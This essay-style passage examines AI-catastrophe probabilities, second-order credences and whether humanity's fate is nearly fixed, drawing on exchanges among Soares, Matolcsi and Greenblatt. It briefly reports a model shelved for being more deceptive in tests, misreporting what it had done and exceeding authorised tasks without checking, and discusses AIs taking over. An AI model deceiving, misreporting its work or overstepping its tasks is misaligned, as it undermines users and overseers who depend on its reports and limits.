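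Someone might put the chance of peace at 80% and of violence at 20%. If she is then asked about six specific kinds of violence, she might find each one easy to imagine and give it a 6% chance. Her estimates for violence now add up to 36%, so her total is 116% unless she lowers her estimate for peace.

Matolcsi's list of tipping events and long lists of ways to fail, such as Soares's, both make this mistake easy. Someone who has a general theory of why AI will end badly may also dismiss close calls too readily, as the experts who relied on covering laws did. A partial remedy is to describe survival and catastrophe in equal detail, then check that their probabilities still add up to 100%. Tetlock and Lebow's results can't settle who is right about AI, because they concern judgements about the past, and nobody knows the true per-world chance of war in 1962 either.

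*Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) found that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone differently when the claims undermined their preferred account of the past, but embraced such claims when they excused the experts' own failed forecasts. This is a reason to distrust what forecasters will say later. If humanity reaches 2040 safely, those who predicted doom will be tempted to say that it nearly happened, and those who predicted safety that doom was never possible.

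### Two decisions in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is always a "trade-off" in safety and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

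Jain's words suggest a narrow failure. Training involves randomness, so in a rerun from before training, the model might have scored slightly better and passed. In a rerun from after the tests, the scores would be the same, so the decision could change only if Jain and her colleagues judged them differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already made opposite choices that August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some model work because of safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. This shows that the choice depends on who is making it. But each company might make the same choice in every rerun, so the difference between them doesn't show that reruns would differ. The outcome would be more open if accidents decided which company was ahead.

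On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic could therefore have chosen otherwise, but by late November it probably wouldn't have. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called for slower progress. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a stock-market filing of 26 October, though it objects that nobody outside the company can verify the original schedule. If events were rerun from mid-November, Anthropic would therefore very likely announce much the same delay. Reruns that start a year or two earlier leave more room for a different decision.

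Amodei believes AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices" of developers and societies, as Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the outcome could still be nearly fixed, since people may make the same choices in every rerun of history.

These decisions may not change the outcome. By 23 November, eight weeks after it shelved Astra, OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6.2 Sol, a model from its next series. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) called the November essay by Anthropic's Amodei a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. A six-week delay to one company's training run might postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because other companies can carry on.

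Delaying dangerous AI capabilities by even two or three days could matter in a close race. Suppose safety researchers must finish some essential work before those capabilities arrive, that they do so in half of all reruns, and that chance events give the gap between the two dates a standard deviation of 60 days. If the safety work continued at the same pace, delaying the capabilities by two and a half days would raise the chance of finishing in time from 50% to about 51.7%, and delaying them by six weeks would raise it to about 76%. If the safety work were three years behind, neither delay would make any practical difference.

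Lifland's view is closer to the last case. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause early, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. On that view, a short delay could matter more for its effect on other people's decisions than for the time it adds.

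A delay in America might also slow Chinese developers directly. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The choices of a few American executives could therefore affect Chinese progress as well as their own companies' schedules. This would make the outcome more open only if those executives could easily have chosen differently and the extra time was enough to change the outcome.

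## The case that the single number is all there is

Soares thinks the outcome is probably already fixed, and Matolcsi thinks it is still open. Others deny that this is a real disagreement, arguing that a probability of a probability is just a probability. On this view, the coin-flip respondent and the two-worlds respondent believe the same thing, since both put p(doom) at 50%.

One reader of Bates's essay used an election to make the argument. Suppose you give 40% credence to Joe Biden having a 70% chance of re-election, and 60% credence to him having a 45% chance. Your credence that he will win is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.55. The reader accepted that probabilities of probabilities can be useful steps in a calculation, but said they always reduce to one number. The two-worlds respondent's 1% and 99% reduce to 50% in the same way.

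Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, points out that anyone who does the sum differently can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose someone holds the 40–60 split but says that Biden's chance is 50% instead of 55%. She will sell you a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if he wins. She will also buy two $100 tickets from you, one for $28 that pays if he wins and the 70% statement is true, and one for $27 that pays if he wins and the 45% statement is true. If Biden wins, she owes you $100 on the first ticket and you owe her $100 on one of the other two. If he loses, none of the tickets pays. Either way, she has paid $55 and received $50, so she loses $5.

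Ross Rheingans-Yoo, another commenter on Bates's essay, gave an example of acting on the average. You win if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. A button pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. Rheingans-Yoo would press it because the average chance of winning is 25%, which gives the button an expected value of $5.

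For some decisions that depend on AI, only the probability of catastrophe matters. Suppose someone must decide once and for all how much to save for a pension. She cares whether there will be a catastrophe, but not whether the outcome is already nearly fixed. If her p(doom) is 50%, she should save the same amount in either case.

*The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a draft essay, questions whether people should always act on the average. In it, a cosmologist has no idea how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that somebody will shut down. He gives 1% credence to the risk being between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, 1% to the next factor of ten, and so on up to 1% for a risk between 10% and 100%. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but his average is 1 in 230. If he acts on the average, he should switch on a device that would certainly prevent a shutdown but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the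 universe, which the essay's author would refuse to do.

A commenter replied that the cosmologist had chosen a bad distribution, but that collapsing it to a single number was fine. That seems right. About nine-tenths of the 1 in 230 figure comes from the 1% credence he gave to the highest range. If he wouldn't switch on the device, he probably doesn't believe there is a 1% chance that the risk is that high.

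### What the collapse leaves out

Kyburg argues against treating second-order probabilities as special. He replaces them with one list of every combination of a hypothesis and an outcome, each with its own probability. In the election example, the four entries are 28% for a win and 12% for a loss if the 70% statement is true, and 27% for a win and 33% for a loss if the 45% statement is true. The two entries for a win add up to the 55%. Kyburg accepts that someone who looks only at totals may lose information.

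The two respondents have the same credence in doom but different beliefs about how it would come about. The two-worlds respondent gives 49.5% credence to alignment being very hard and catastrophe following. The coin-flip respondent gives that combination no credence, because he is certain that alignment is moderately hard.

*The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* also shows why a person might want to keep the list. Harriet gives 5% credence to a model in which doom is almost certain whatever humanity does, 70% to one in which the risk is 1%, and 25% to one in which it is about one in a trillion. Her p(doom) is 5.7%. She then reads that the world's security is weaker than she thought, which raises the risk only in the 1% model. If that risk doubles to 2%, her p(doom) rises to 6.4%. If she had remembered only the 5.7%, she might have doubled it to 11.4%.

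Another commenter told the reader who gave the election example that probabilities of probabilities can make sense if you say what each level is about. For AI, one level could be how hard alignment is and the other what people do about it. The reader then agreed that the uncollapsed probabilities can contain more information than the single number.

### Whether there is a chance to be unsure about

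A coin can be biased, so it makes sense to be unsure about its objective chance of landing heads, meaning a chance that doesn't depend on what anybody believes. One commenter doubted that AI catastrophe has an objective chance. The commenter thought such chances usually require a clear random mechanism, and noted that some people would allow them only for quantum events. If AI catastrophe has no objective chance, nobody can be unsure what that chance is.

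The commenter was responding to Bates, who had compared AI risk to a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that a bad electrician called Smith wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year and the others have a 1% chance, which averages to 10% if Smith wired about 18% of the houses. Bates said that the owner really lives in either a 1% house or a 50% house. The commenter replied that if there are no objective chances here, what she learns about Smith is just more evidence about whether her house will burn down, and the two levels of probability don't make sense.

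But the distinction doesn't need objective chances. The owner's credence in a fire is 50% if Smith did the wiring and 1% if he didn't, and both are ordinary credences. The per-world chance θ can likewise be treated as the credence a reasonable person would have in catastrophe if she knew all the facts that stay fixed across reruns.

This is close to how the philosopher David Lewis connects chance with credence in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). He pictures all possible worlds divided into tiny squares. Worlds in the same square share a history up to now and the rules for how chances depend on history. Worlds where a given event happens are black and the rest are white. From a distance each square looks grey, and the darkness of the square containing our world is the event's chance.

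Lewis's squares include every detail of history, however hard to discover. In a deterministic universe, each square would therefore be all black or all white and every chance would be 0 or 1, so the coin-flip respondent would be wrong. Lewis accepted that chance and determinism are incompatible.

Handfield and Wilson (2013) disagree in *Chance and Context*. Gamblers talk about a coin's chance of landing heads without first asking whether physics is deterministic, and scientists talk about larger systems the same way. Handfield and Wilson therefore treat chance as relative to a body of evidence, which can leave out some physical details. In ordinary talk, that evidence consists of facts people could know. A fair coin can then have a 50% chance of landing heads even if its exact starting position and speed determine the result. The per-world chance is likewise relative to the large-scale facts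 at the branch point.

The objection still has some force, because one must also decide how to weight the small details that vary within a square. The choice hardly matters for a fast-spinning coin. A tiny change in speed turns heads into tails, so almost any sensible weighting of the possible speeds gives heads about half the time. Nobody has shown that the choice matters so little for AI catastrophe. Two people might agree on every large-scale fact but weight the details differently, and so disagree about whether 30% or 60% of reruns end in catastrophe. θ may therefore be too vague to have a precise value, but it can still be clear whether that share is nearly all, hardly any, or somewhere in between.

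### A split needs a reason

If θ depends on which facts stay fixed, a person might choose the facts to get the answer she wants. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, credits this warning to Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of probability as degree of belief. By choosing how to divide up the possibilities, she can produce any spread of probabilities with the right average. In the extreme case, she separates the worlds where the event happens from those where it doesn't, as with the coin in 2040, and everybody's rerun correlation is 1.

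Pearl's example is a hidden bell that will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. The probability of heads is 100% if the bell rings and 0% if it doesn't, but learning that the bell exists makes nobody less confident that the probability is 50%. Pearl concludes that a split should use an event's causes and leave out its consequences. A bell that rang before the toss and somehow influenced it would count. He also leaves out causes too fine for ordinary conversation, such as the coin's exact momentum.

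For AI, this rules out dividing worlds by whether anyone is alive in 2100, but allows dividing them by how hard alignment is.

A sensible split can give moderate probabilities. In another of Pearl's examples, which also comes from de Finetti, a football team's chance of winning ranges from 40% to 70% depending on whether its star player is suspended, whether the pitch is wet and whether the players will get a bonus. The average is 53%, and the equivalent of the rerun correlation is only about 0.02, so someone who knew all three facts would still be very unsure who would win.

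Pearl's rule rules out the silliest splits but leaves many others. The difficulty of alignment, the result of an election and the mood of an official are all causes that people discuss in ordinary language. Rheingans-Yoo's rule is to choose among them by asking what one can't change.

He illustrates it with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. Suppose chance selects an urn, and then someone draws a ball from it. There might be two equally likely urns, with risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, or of 19% and 1%. Or there might be a one-in-ten chance of getting an urn with a risk of 99.1%, and otherwise an urn with a risk of 0.1%. The overall risk is 10% in all three cases.

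How much we can reduce the risk depends on whether we can affect which urn comes up or only the draw from it. Rheingans-Yoo thinks the natural reaction is that trying to reduce the risk is least useful in the 99.1%-or-0.1% case, where the result is almost settled once chance has selected the urn. That reaction assumes we can affect only the draw. If each urn holds 1,000 balls, we could replace ten dangerous balls with safe ones in whichever urn comes up (or all the dangerous balls, if there are fewer than ten), or we could make sure that the safer urn comes up. The table shows how much each would reduce the 10% risk.

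| Risks of the two urns | Rerun correlation, if reruns start after chance selects the urn | Replacing ten balls | Ensuring the safer urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | almost 0 | 1 percentage point | 0.1 points |
| 19% or 1% | 0.09 | 1 point | 9 points |
| 99.1% or 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.19 points | 9.9 points |

Replacing balls is least useful in the 99.1%-or-0.1% case, but making sure the safer urn is chosen is most useful there and removes almost all the risk. We therefore can't judge how useful an action is from the spread of probabilities unless we also know which step the action affects. Rheingans-Yoo advises dividing the possibilities by things the action can't change, working out its effect in each group, and then averaging.

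He applied this to one of Bates's survey questions, about whether aligned AGI would be much harder to build than misaligned AGI. Suppose a quarter of experts answer "almost certainly not" and three-quarters answer "almost certainly". We might conclude that there is a three-quarters chance that alignment is hopeless. On one reading, it is as if God rolled a die to decide how hard alignment would be. We can't change the roll, and our work might be worthless because it would make little difference in either the easy world or the hard one.

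On his other reading, the three-quarters is the chance that almost anyone will be able to develop AGI, including many groups with few resources and no alignment team, for whom aligning it would be nearly impossible. The remaining quarter is the chance that only well-resourced developers will be able to build it, and they could easily add an alignment team. Work that keeps AGI in the hands of developers with alignment teams could then be very valuable. The experts would give the same answers on both readings, so we can't decide from their answers alone whether to do this work.

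The best split for making a decision may not be the best one for thinking about reruns. Who can develop AGI might depend mainly on the cost of chips, which small accidents would hardly affect. The same groups could then develop it in nearly every rerun, but a treaty that restricted chips could still change that, just as taking three tonnes off the lorry could save the bridge. Rheingans-Yoo's argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks safety work is pointless because the outcome is nearly fixed. It doesn't show that accidents could easily change the outcome, or that it is meaningless to ask whether they could. To answer that question, we have good reason to hold the large-scale facts fixed and vary the small ones.

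### Same odds, different expectations

*The Ap Distribution*, which explains an idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, compares a coin you know is fair with one you know always lands the same way up, though you don't know which way. Before any tosses, you should give 50% credence to heads for either coin. After seeing one toss of each, you should still give 50% credence to heads on the fair coin's next toss, but you know how the other coin will land every time.

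A bet on a single toss wouldn't show which coin you think you have, but a bet that two tosses will match would. You should give that bet a 50% chance of winning with the fair coin and a 100% chance with the other. The two respondents would likewise bet differently on whether two reruns of history would end the same way. Nobody can rerun history, so this might not persuade someone who thinks beliefs are only worth discussing if people can bet on them. But the two respondents would also offer different odds on how hard alignment will turn out to be, and people might be able to settle that bet.

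Lewis calls a credence "resilient", a term he credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, if new evidence won't easily shift it. If you are certain that a coin is fair and then learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, you should probably start to doubt that it is fair. But if you stubbornly remain certain, your credence in heads on the next toss should still be 50%. Even a resilient credence should change if a reliable witness tells you how the toss landed. The coin-flip respondent's 50% is resilient, at least until the coin lands in 2040.

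A single number can also stay the same after somebody has learned something. Pearl imagines a faulty machine that makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails, and the rest fair. Your credence that a coin from this machine will land heads is 50%. If it lands heads once, your credence that it will do so again rises to 99%. If it then lands tails, it must be one of the fair coins, and your credence returns to 50%, even though you started out almost sure that every toss would be the same.

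The same could happen to the two-worlds respondent. If research showed that alignment was neither very easy nor very hard, she might still put p(doom) at 50%, but she would now agree with the coin-flip respondent. Anyone who asked only for her p(doom) would think she hadn't changed her mind.

She may never get such evidence, but that wouldn't make her 50% any more like his. Pearl discusses a patient whose chance of stomach cancer is 10%, based only on how common it is at the clinic. A specialist would normally want to ask the patient many questions before acting on that figure. If the patient refuses to answer, the specialist's estimate stays at 10%, but she has no more reason to be confident in it. Likewise, if nobody can find out how hard alignment is until it is too late, both respondents may stay at 50% until the end and still disagree about whether a lucky accident could save humanity.

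## How small a change would alter the outcome

In 2024, Soares and Matolcsi argued about how lucky such an accident would have to be. They were commenting on Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined in on Matolcsi's side.

Matolcsi proposed that if humanity survives in some Everett branches, the survivors could promise planets to AIs that take over in other branches but leave people alive on Earth. The smaller the share of branches where humanity survives, the less the survivors could offer.

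### What 2⁻⁷⁵ meant

Soares thought the survivors might have almost nothing to offer. If humanity is "75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory", it survives in 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches, or about 1 in 38 sextillion. In that case, he wrote, the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the losers, even if they gave up all their matter in exchange.

An AI that values all stars equally would give up one star in nearly every branch and receive stars in only 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches, so it would need about 3.8 × 10²² stars in each of those branches to break even. Matolcsi's post cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that three galaxies pass out of reach each year, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, which implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies. At 100 billion stars each, the survivors would have about 2⁷⁰ stars to trade, so Soares's back-of-the-envelope figure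 is roughly right.

Matolcsi read 2⁻⁷⁵ as an estimate of humanity's chance of survival and said he didn't believe it. Soares answered that it was only the threshold for buying a star. Soares did guess that the actual share was far lower, assuming that humanity is in a world where it fails and that the survivors are people whom the dead would have regarded as themselves.

The first condition makes the guess compatible with a moderate p(doom), because for the two-worlds respondent the tiny share would apply only in the world where alignment is very hard. Soares compared the outcome to the speed of light. Our credence that something can travel faster than light should probably be more than one in a billion, but we don't think that one photon in a billion does.

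Much of the exchange was about "bitflips" rather than shares of branches. Someone who could choose the results of 75 quantum coin tosses could steer history into any one of 2⁷⁵ equally large groups of branches. So asking whether 75 well-chosen flips could save humanity is roughly the same as asking whether humanity survives in more than 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches.

A share as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ is more plausible than it looks if the only relevant accidents are small and numerous. Their total then follows a bell curve, and the chance that it lands at least ten standard deviations above the average is below 2⁻⁷⁵. If the combined effect of illnesses, late grants and similar accidents on the amount of safety research has a standard deviation of 2%, and humanity needs 20% more research than it will get, accidents would make up the shortfall in fewer than 2⁻⁷⁵ of reruns.

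Rare, large accidents make a share below 2⁻⁷⁵ much harder to believe. Matolcsi put the yearly chance that a person as important to AI safety as Soares dies, falls gravely ill or loses their career to a scandal at 0.1% or more. If AI executives face the same risk independently, the chance that seven particular executives all suffer such a misfortune in one year is at least 10⁻²¹, or about 38 times 2⁻⁷⁵. The share could be below 2⁻⁷⁵ only if humanity would still be doomed without those seven people, presumably because their replacements would continue their work.

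Soares suggested, as a very rough rule of thumb, that saving a doomed population should take about as many bits as specifying a friendly AI, given what that population already knows. Seventy-five bits can specify only about sixteen random letters, so if a long technical solution had to arise by luck, the chance would be far below 2⁻⁷⁵. But the rule seems wrong if an accident could save humanity by giving researchers time to find the solution themselves, for example by halting chip production, as in Matolcsi's Taiwan example.

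### Moving the branch point

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Soares had written about branches that split off at the "last minute", and Matolcsi thought he meant the final sixty seconds. Soares had chosen the phrase because it could cover various timescales. He wanted to start from an extreme case that everyone would accept, and then ask what happened as the branch point moved earlier.

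In that extreme case, where people have already heard "the thunder of the self-replicating factories" coming towards them, Soares thought it obvious that they would survive in far fewer than 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches.

He started late because people can be strict about who counts as the same person. He had seen a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and be sad that somebody else would get to eat it. Anyone who feels that way will think they exist only in branches that split off very recently. Matolcsi was willing to include any branch with genetically the same people, and for his own proposal he saw no reason to start later than 200 years ago.

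Soares was much less sure about reruns that start a few years before the end. If Earth was doomed, his best guess was that saving it in a rerun starting in 2024 would take more than 75 flips, though the number also depended on how much time was left. He said he hadn't thought about it in detail, might not be imagining clever enough uses for the flips, and expected that arguments could change his mind.

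He thought 75 flips would very likely be enough for reruns that start fifty years earlier. Small accidents decide which children people have, so after a few decades much of the population is different. His claim was that if a particular population comes nowhere near success, tiny accidents are very unlikely to make that same population succeed. He had never claimed that fewer than 1 in 2⁷⁵ possible human populations would succeed.

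But an earlier branch point doesn't necessarily make the outcome a coin flip. Soares also considered all branches since about 12,000 years ago. Assuming our civilisation fails at alignment, he doubted that humanity survives in even 1% of them, because doom looked to him like a consequence of how recorded history had gone. A survival rate of 0.5%, for example, would be more than a hundred billion billion times 2⁻⁷⁵, but the outcome would still be nearly fixed.

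### The argument from births and illnesses

Matolcsi thought Soares's career was evidence against him. Soares's birth was a chance event, since a slightly different history would have given his parents a different child. If chance events over the past fifty years can change the probability of solving alignment by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's life's work can't change it by more than that. Matolcsi concluded that he should buy malaria nets instead, because it's fairly easy to calculate how much good they do.

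The premise about births is plausible. Saunders's *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability* describes branching as constant and extremely rapid at the level of molecular motions, even in an idle apparatus. Such motions help determine which sperm reaches an egg. Soares was fairly confident that quantum events can change who is born, which is why he distinguished decades from years.

Greenblatt then supposed that if Soares had never existed, the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion. He said a much lower figure would be somewhat surprising and might be a reason for Soares to do something else. If one quantum event 35 years ago (Greenblatt's guess at Soares's age) could determine whether someone as useful as Soares was born, a single bit of luck could reduce the risk by 1 in 10 billion. That reduction is nearly four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵, and it leaves another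 74 bits unused.

For reruns that start only ten years back, Greenblatt used illness instead of birth. Perhaps ten bits, used to change the weather or which children are born, could spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. If each of the 1,040 weeks in a twenty-year career contributes equally, one week reduces the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion, which is still billions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

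Matolcsi gave a version for a single year. Counting everything from careers that end to weeks lost to illness, he estimated that a branch at the 90th percentile of luck would contain about a hundredth of a year more work like Soares's than a branch with median luck. He said Soares's view implied that the two branches' probabilities of success differed by less than 2⁻⁷². He presumably got that figure by reasoning that if humanity survives in 2⁻⁷⁵ of all branches, it can survive in at most ten times that share of the luckiest tenth.

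A year's work could then be worth at most a hundred times as much, or about 2⁻⁶⁵. Matolcsi gave a looser limit of 2⁻⁶². Even at that limit, a year's work would save an average of two billionths of a life among the eight billion people alive today. He accepted that this might still be worthwhile if the stakes were astronomical, since a catastrophe would also prevent all future generations. But he thought Soares should work on malaria if the share of surviving branches were 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

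### An average over possible worlds

The argument from births is hard to rebut within any one possible world. If a researcher raises humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion in the actual world, humanity must survive in at least that share of the reruns where she is born. Even if only one rerun in a billion produced anybody as useful as her, humanity would survive in at least 1 in 10¹⁹ of all reruns, which is nearly 4,000 times 2⁻⁷⁵.

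But when a researcher says she expects to make a difference of 1 in 10 billion, she is averaging over all the worlds she thinks possible. She might make no real difference in almost all of them. The table gives an example in which the reruns start just before she was conceived.

| Possible world | Her credence | Humanity survives, with her | Humanity survives, without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | just under 50% | in all but 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of reruns | in all but about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
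| Alignment is hard | just under 50% | in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of reruns | in about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| The outcome is in the balance | 1 in a million | in 50.01% of reruns | in 50% |

Her work makes a difference of 1 in 10,000 in the bottom row, and she gives that row a credence of one in a million. The expected difference is therefore 1 in 10 billion, which is Greenblatt's figure, even though she is 99.9999% confident that the outcome is fixed far beyond 2⁻⁷⁵.

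Soares was talking about worlds in which humanity fails. If she learned that humanity does fail, she would still be about 99.9999% confident that it survives in only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of reruns. But the average share of reruns in which it survives would be about 1 in 2 million, almost all of it from the rare balanced worlds. So Greenblatt could be right that the average is far above 2⁻⁷⁵ even if Soares is right about almost every world in which humanity fails.

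Greenblatt noticed the gap himself and called his argument "a bit messy", because some logical facts presumably imply that Soares will be very helpful and others that he won't. He had averaged over those facts, when he needed the effect across the quantum branches. He wasn't sure how to make the argument exactly right, but thought it was roughly right.

I don't think "roughly right" is enough for an argument about the actual world, because the example fits every number in the argument and the outcome is still fixed in almost every world.

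It does show that anyone who expects to shift the odds by 1 in 10 billion must give some credence to worlds where accidents matter. If she could shift them by at most 1 in 10,000 in the most favourable world, that credence must be at least 1 in a million.

The ten-year version also assumes that an extra week of work adds benefit in proportion to its share of a career. In the threshold model, this can be true on average across worlds but false in almost all of them.

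### Working on a nearly fixed outcome

Matolcsi kept asking why Soares worked on AI safety at all. Soares asked whether people in a deterministic universe should give up, and said his choices were meaningful because of the worlds where they affected the chances of survival. In the table, that means the researcher should plan as though the outcome could still go either way, however unlikely she thinks that is.

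She can use this to decide which worlds to plan for, but not whether safety work is better than malaria nets. With eight billion people alive, a difference of 1 in 10 billion saves an average of 0.8 lives over a career. A generous donor could save far more people with nets, so she would need to count future generations to prefer safety work. If she raised her credence in the balanced world from one in a million to 1%, her career would save an average of 8,000 people alive today, even though she would still be 99% confident that the outcome was fixed beyond 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi's conclusion about malaria therefore follows for someone who is certain that the share is tiny in every possible world, but not for someone who thinks it is tiny in most of them.

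The degree to which the outcome is fixed also matters. If humanity's survival depends on one irreplaceable researcher's work over the next ten years, and she has a 0.1% chance each year of dying or having to stop, humanity is lost in about 1% of reruns. The outcome is nearly fixed in the ordinary sense, even though everything depends on her. No single person could matter that much if the outcome were fixed to within 2⁻⁷⁵, because anyone's chance of dying or having to stop within ten years is much higher than that.

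One commenter pointed out that many people's work together might make a difference even if a single life's work can't, so the reasons for working on alignment could resemble the reasons for voting. For example, survival might require twelve governments to halt AI development. If each had an independent 1% chance of halting by accident, all twelve would halt in 10⁻²⁴ of reruns, which is below 2⁻⁷⁵. A campaign that gave all twelve the same good reason to halt could have a much better chance. The example supports the commenter's point only if accidents rarely produce such a campaign, or a disaster that would persuade the governments just as well.

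Another commenter thought Soares's view favoured different work. Suppose alignment is either almost impossible, with a survival chance of 10⁻²⁰, or easy, with a survival chance of 95%. In the easy world, the remaining 5% risk comes mostly from other dangers, such as people using weaker AI systems to destroy themselves. For someone who thinks the two worlds are equally likely, removing a tenth of that risk would raise humanity's chance of survival by a quarter of a percentage point, while alignment research would achieve almost nothing in either world. This is a good objection to working on alignment if those are the only two possibilities, but it is much weaker if there is also a reasonable chance that alignment is difficult and still achievable.

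### What Soares conceded

Matolcsi eventually asked Soares to acknowledge that a survival share "vastly below" 2⁻⁷⁵, starting from the present, was probably mistaken. Soares agreed that the share was higher than that in at least some worlds he considered plausible. He also agreed that his reason to act came from worlds where Earth only looks beyond saving. But he didn't agree that most of the doomed worlds were fewer than a hundred flips from victory, and he said his view didn't depend on the question.

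Soares later conceded two points on a different question, whether survivors could work out which AIs to pay. He and Matolcsi had each offered to bet $100 on how a panel of judges would answer it. While they were settling the terms, Matolcsi persuaded him that part of his argument was wrong. They never ran the bet, and the concessions didn't change Soares's guess about how many flips it would take to save a doomed Earth.

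Soares and Greenblatt also disagreed about how strongly failures are correlated across civilisations that look about as competent as ours. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. He guessed that even in the worst 10% of worlds, 30% of such civilisations would avoid one, though he said he hadn't thought about this very carefully. Soares thought there was a decent chance that their failures were "hypercorrelated", because much of his credence in doom came from worlds where alignment is far too hard for any civilisation like ours.

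If 70% is the highest takeover rate Greenblatt thinks possible, the correlation between two such civilisations is at most about 0.54. Reruns of our history from 2024 would resemble one another much more than separate civilisations do, because they would start with the same people, companies and governments. So Greenblatt could accept that limit and still think our own outcome is nearly fixed.

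## Whether published estimates mix the two

In *What to read on the informal multi world model*, a LessWrong user asked about the origin of the forum's habit of talking about "worlds where alignment is easy" and "worlds where it is hard". One commenter treated a 99% chance of annihilation as a guarantee that people would survive in the other 1% of worlds.

The discussion was about Everett branches, and the commenter had just mentioned Yudkowsky's p(doom). The inference would be right if 99% were the per-world chance, but Yudkowsky's figure is a credence. Suppose someone is 99% sure that humanity survives in only one branch in a trillion, and 1% sure that it survives in practically all of them. Her p(doom) is 99%, but the share of surviving branches isn't close to 1% in either case.

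Two people corrected the mistake. One said that a degree of belief can't be compared with a proportion of branches. The other said that some of our uncertainty is about how processes already under way will turn out, not about which branch we will end up in. Humanity might die in every branch, survive in every branch, or survive in only some, and we don't know which. When asked what kind of probability they meant, the person who had made the 1% claim replied that it was subjective if it wasn't objective, "or both".

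Somebody else argued that some branches will almost certainly survive. If a computer gives a wrong answer only when cosmic rays flip 200 particular bits, each with a chance of 10⁻¹², the chance of an error is 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰, but the error still happens in some branches. The Earth is far less predictable than that computer, so it would be astonishing if humanity died in every branch. This is a good argument that survivors exist somewhere, but it doesn't support the figure of 1%, because it would hold even if only a 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰ share of branches survived. The same person thought that most of our uncertainty about AI comes from not knowing which model of the world is right, rather than from quantum events.

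A similar confusion appears in academic work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses experts' published figures, which range from 0% to almost 100%, to choose illustrative values for a model of AI risk. It then refers to "immense uncertainty with regard to the true p(doom)". If "the true p(doom)" means the per-world chance θ, it could be far from the figure an expert gives, as it is for the two-worlds respondent, who says 50% but is certain that θ is not 50%.

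*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) figures for well-known people, including 50% for Karnofsky and 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It gives three reasons why such figures are hard to compare: many people don't give a time frame, they mean different things by "doom", and their estimates are sensitive to assumptions about AI development, alignment and institutions. But even if Karnofsky and Christiano agreed on a date and a definition, their percentages wouldn't show whether they expected reruns to differ.

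### Bates's attempt to recover the spread

In a 2022 essay, Bates tried to infer a spread of possible risks from people's stated percentages. He wrote it for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI was invented. The fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

He started from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which divides the path to catastrophe into six steps that all have to happen. Bates adapted them so that they assumed AGI would be invented and left out deliberate misuse:

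- People have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
- Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Nobody deliberately uses the AI to cause human extinction.
- Some of the agents in use seek power in harmful ways.
- Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

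Forty-two readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten answered his survey, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. Each respondent gave one percentage for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we haven't seen any aliens. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk from out-of-control AI is under 3%.

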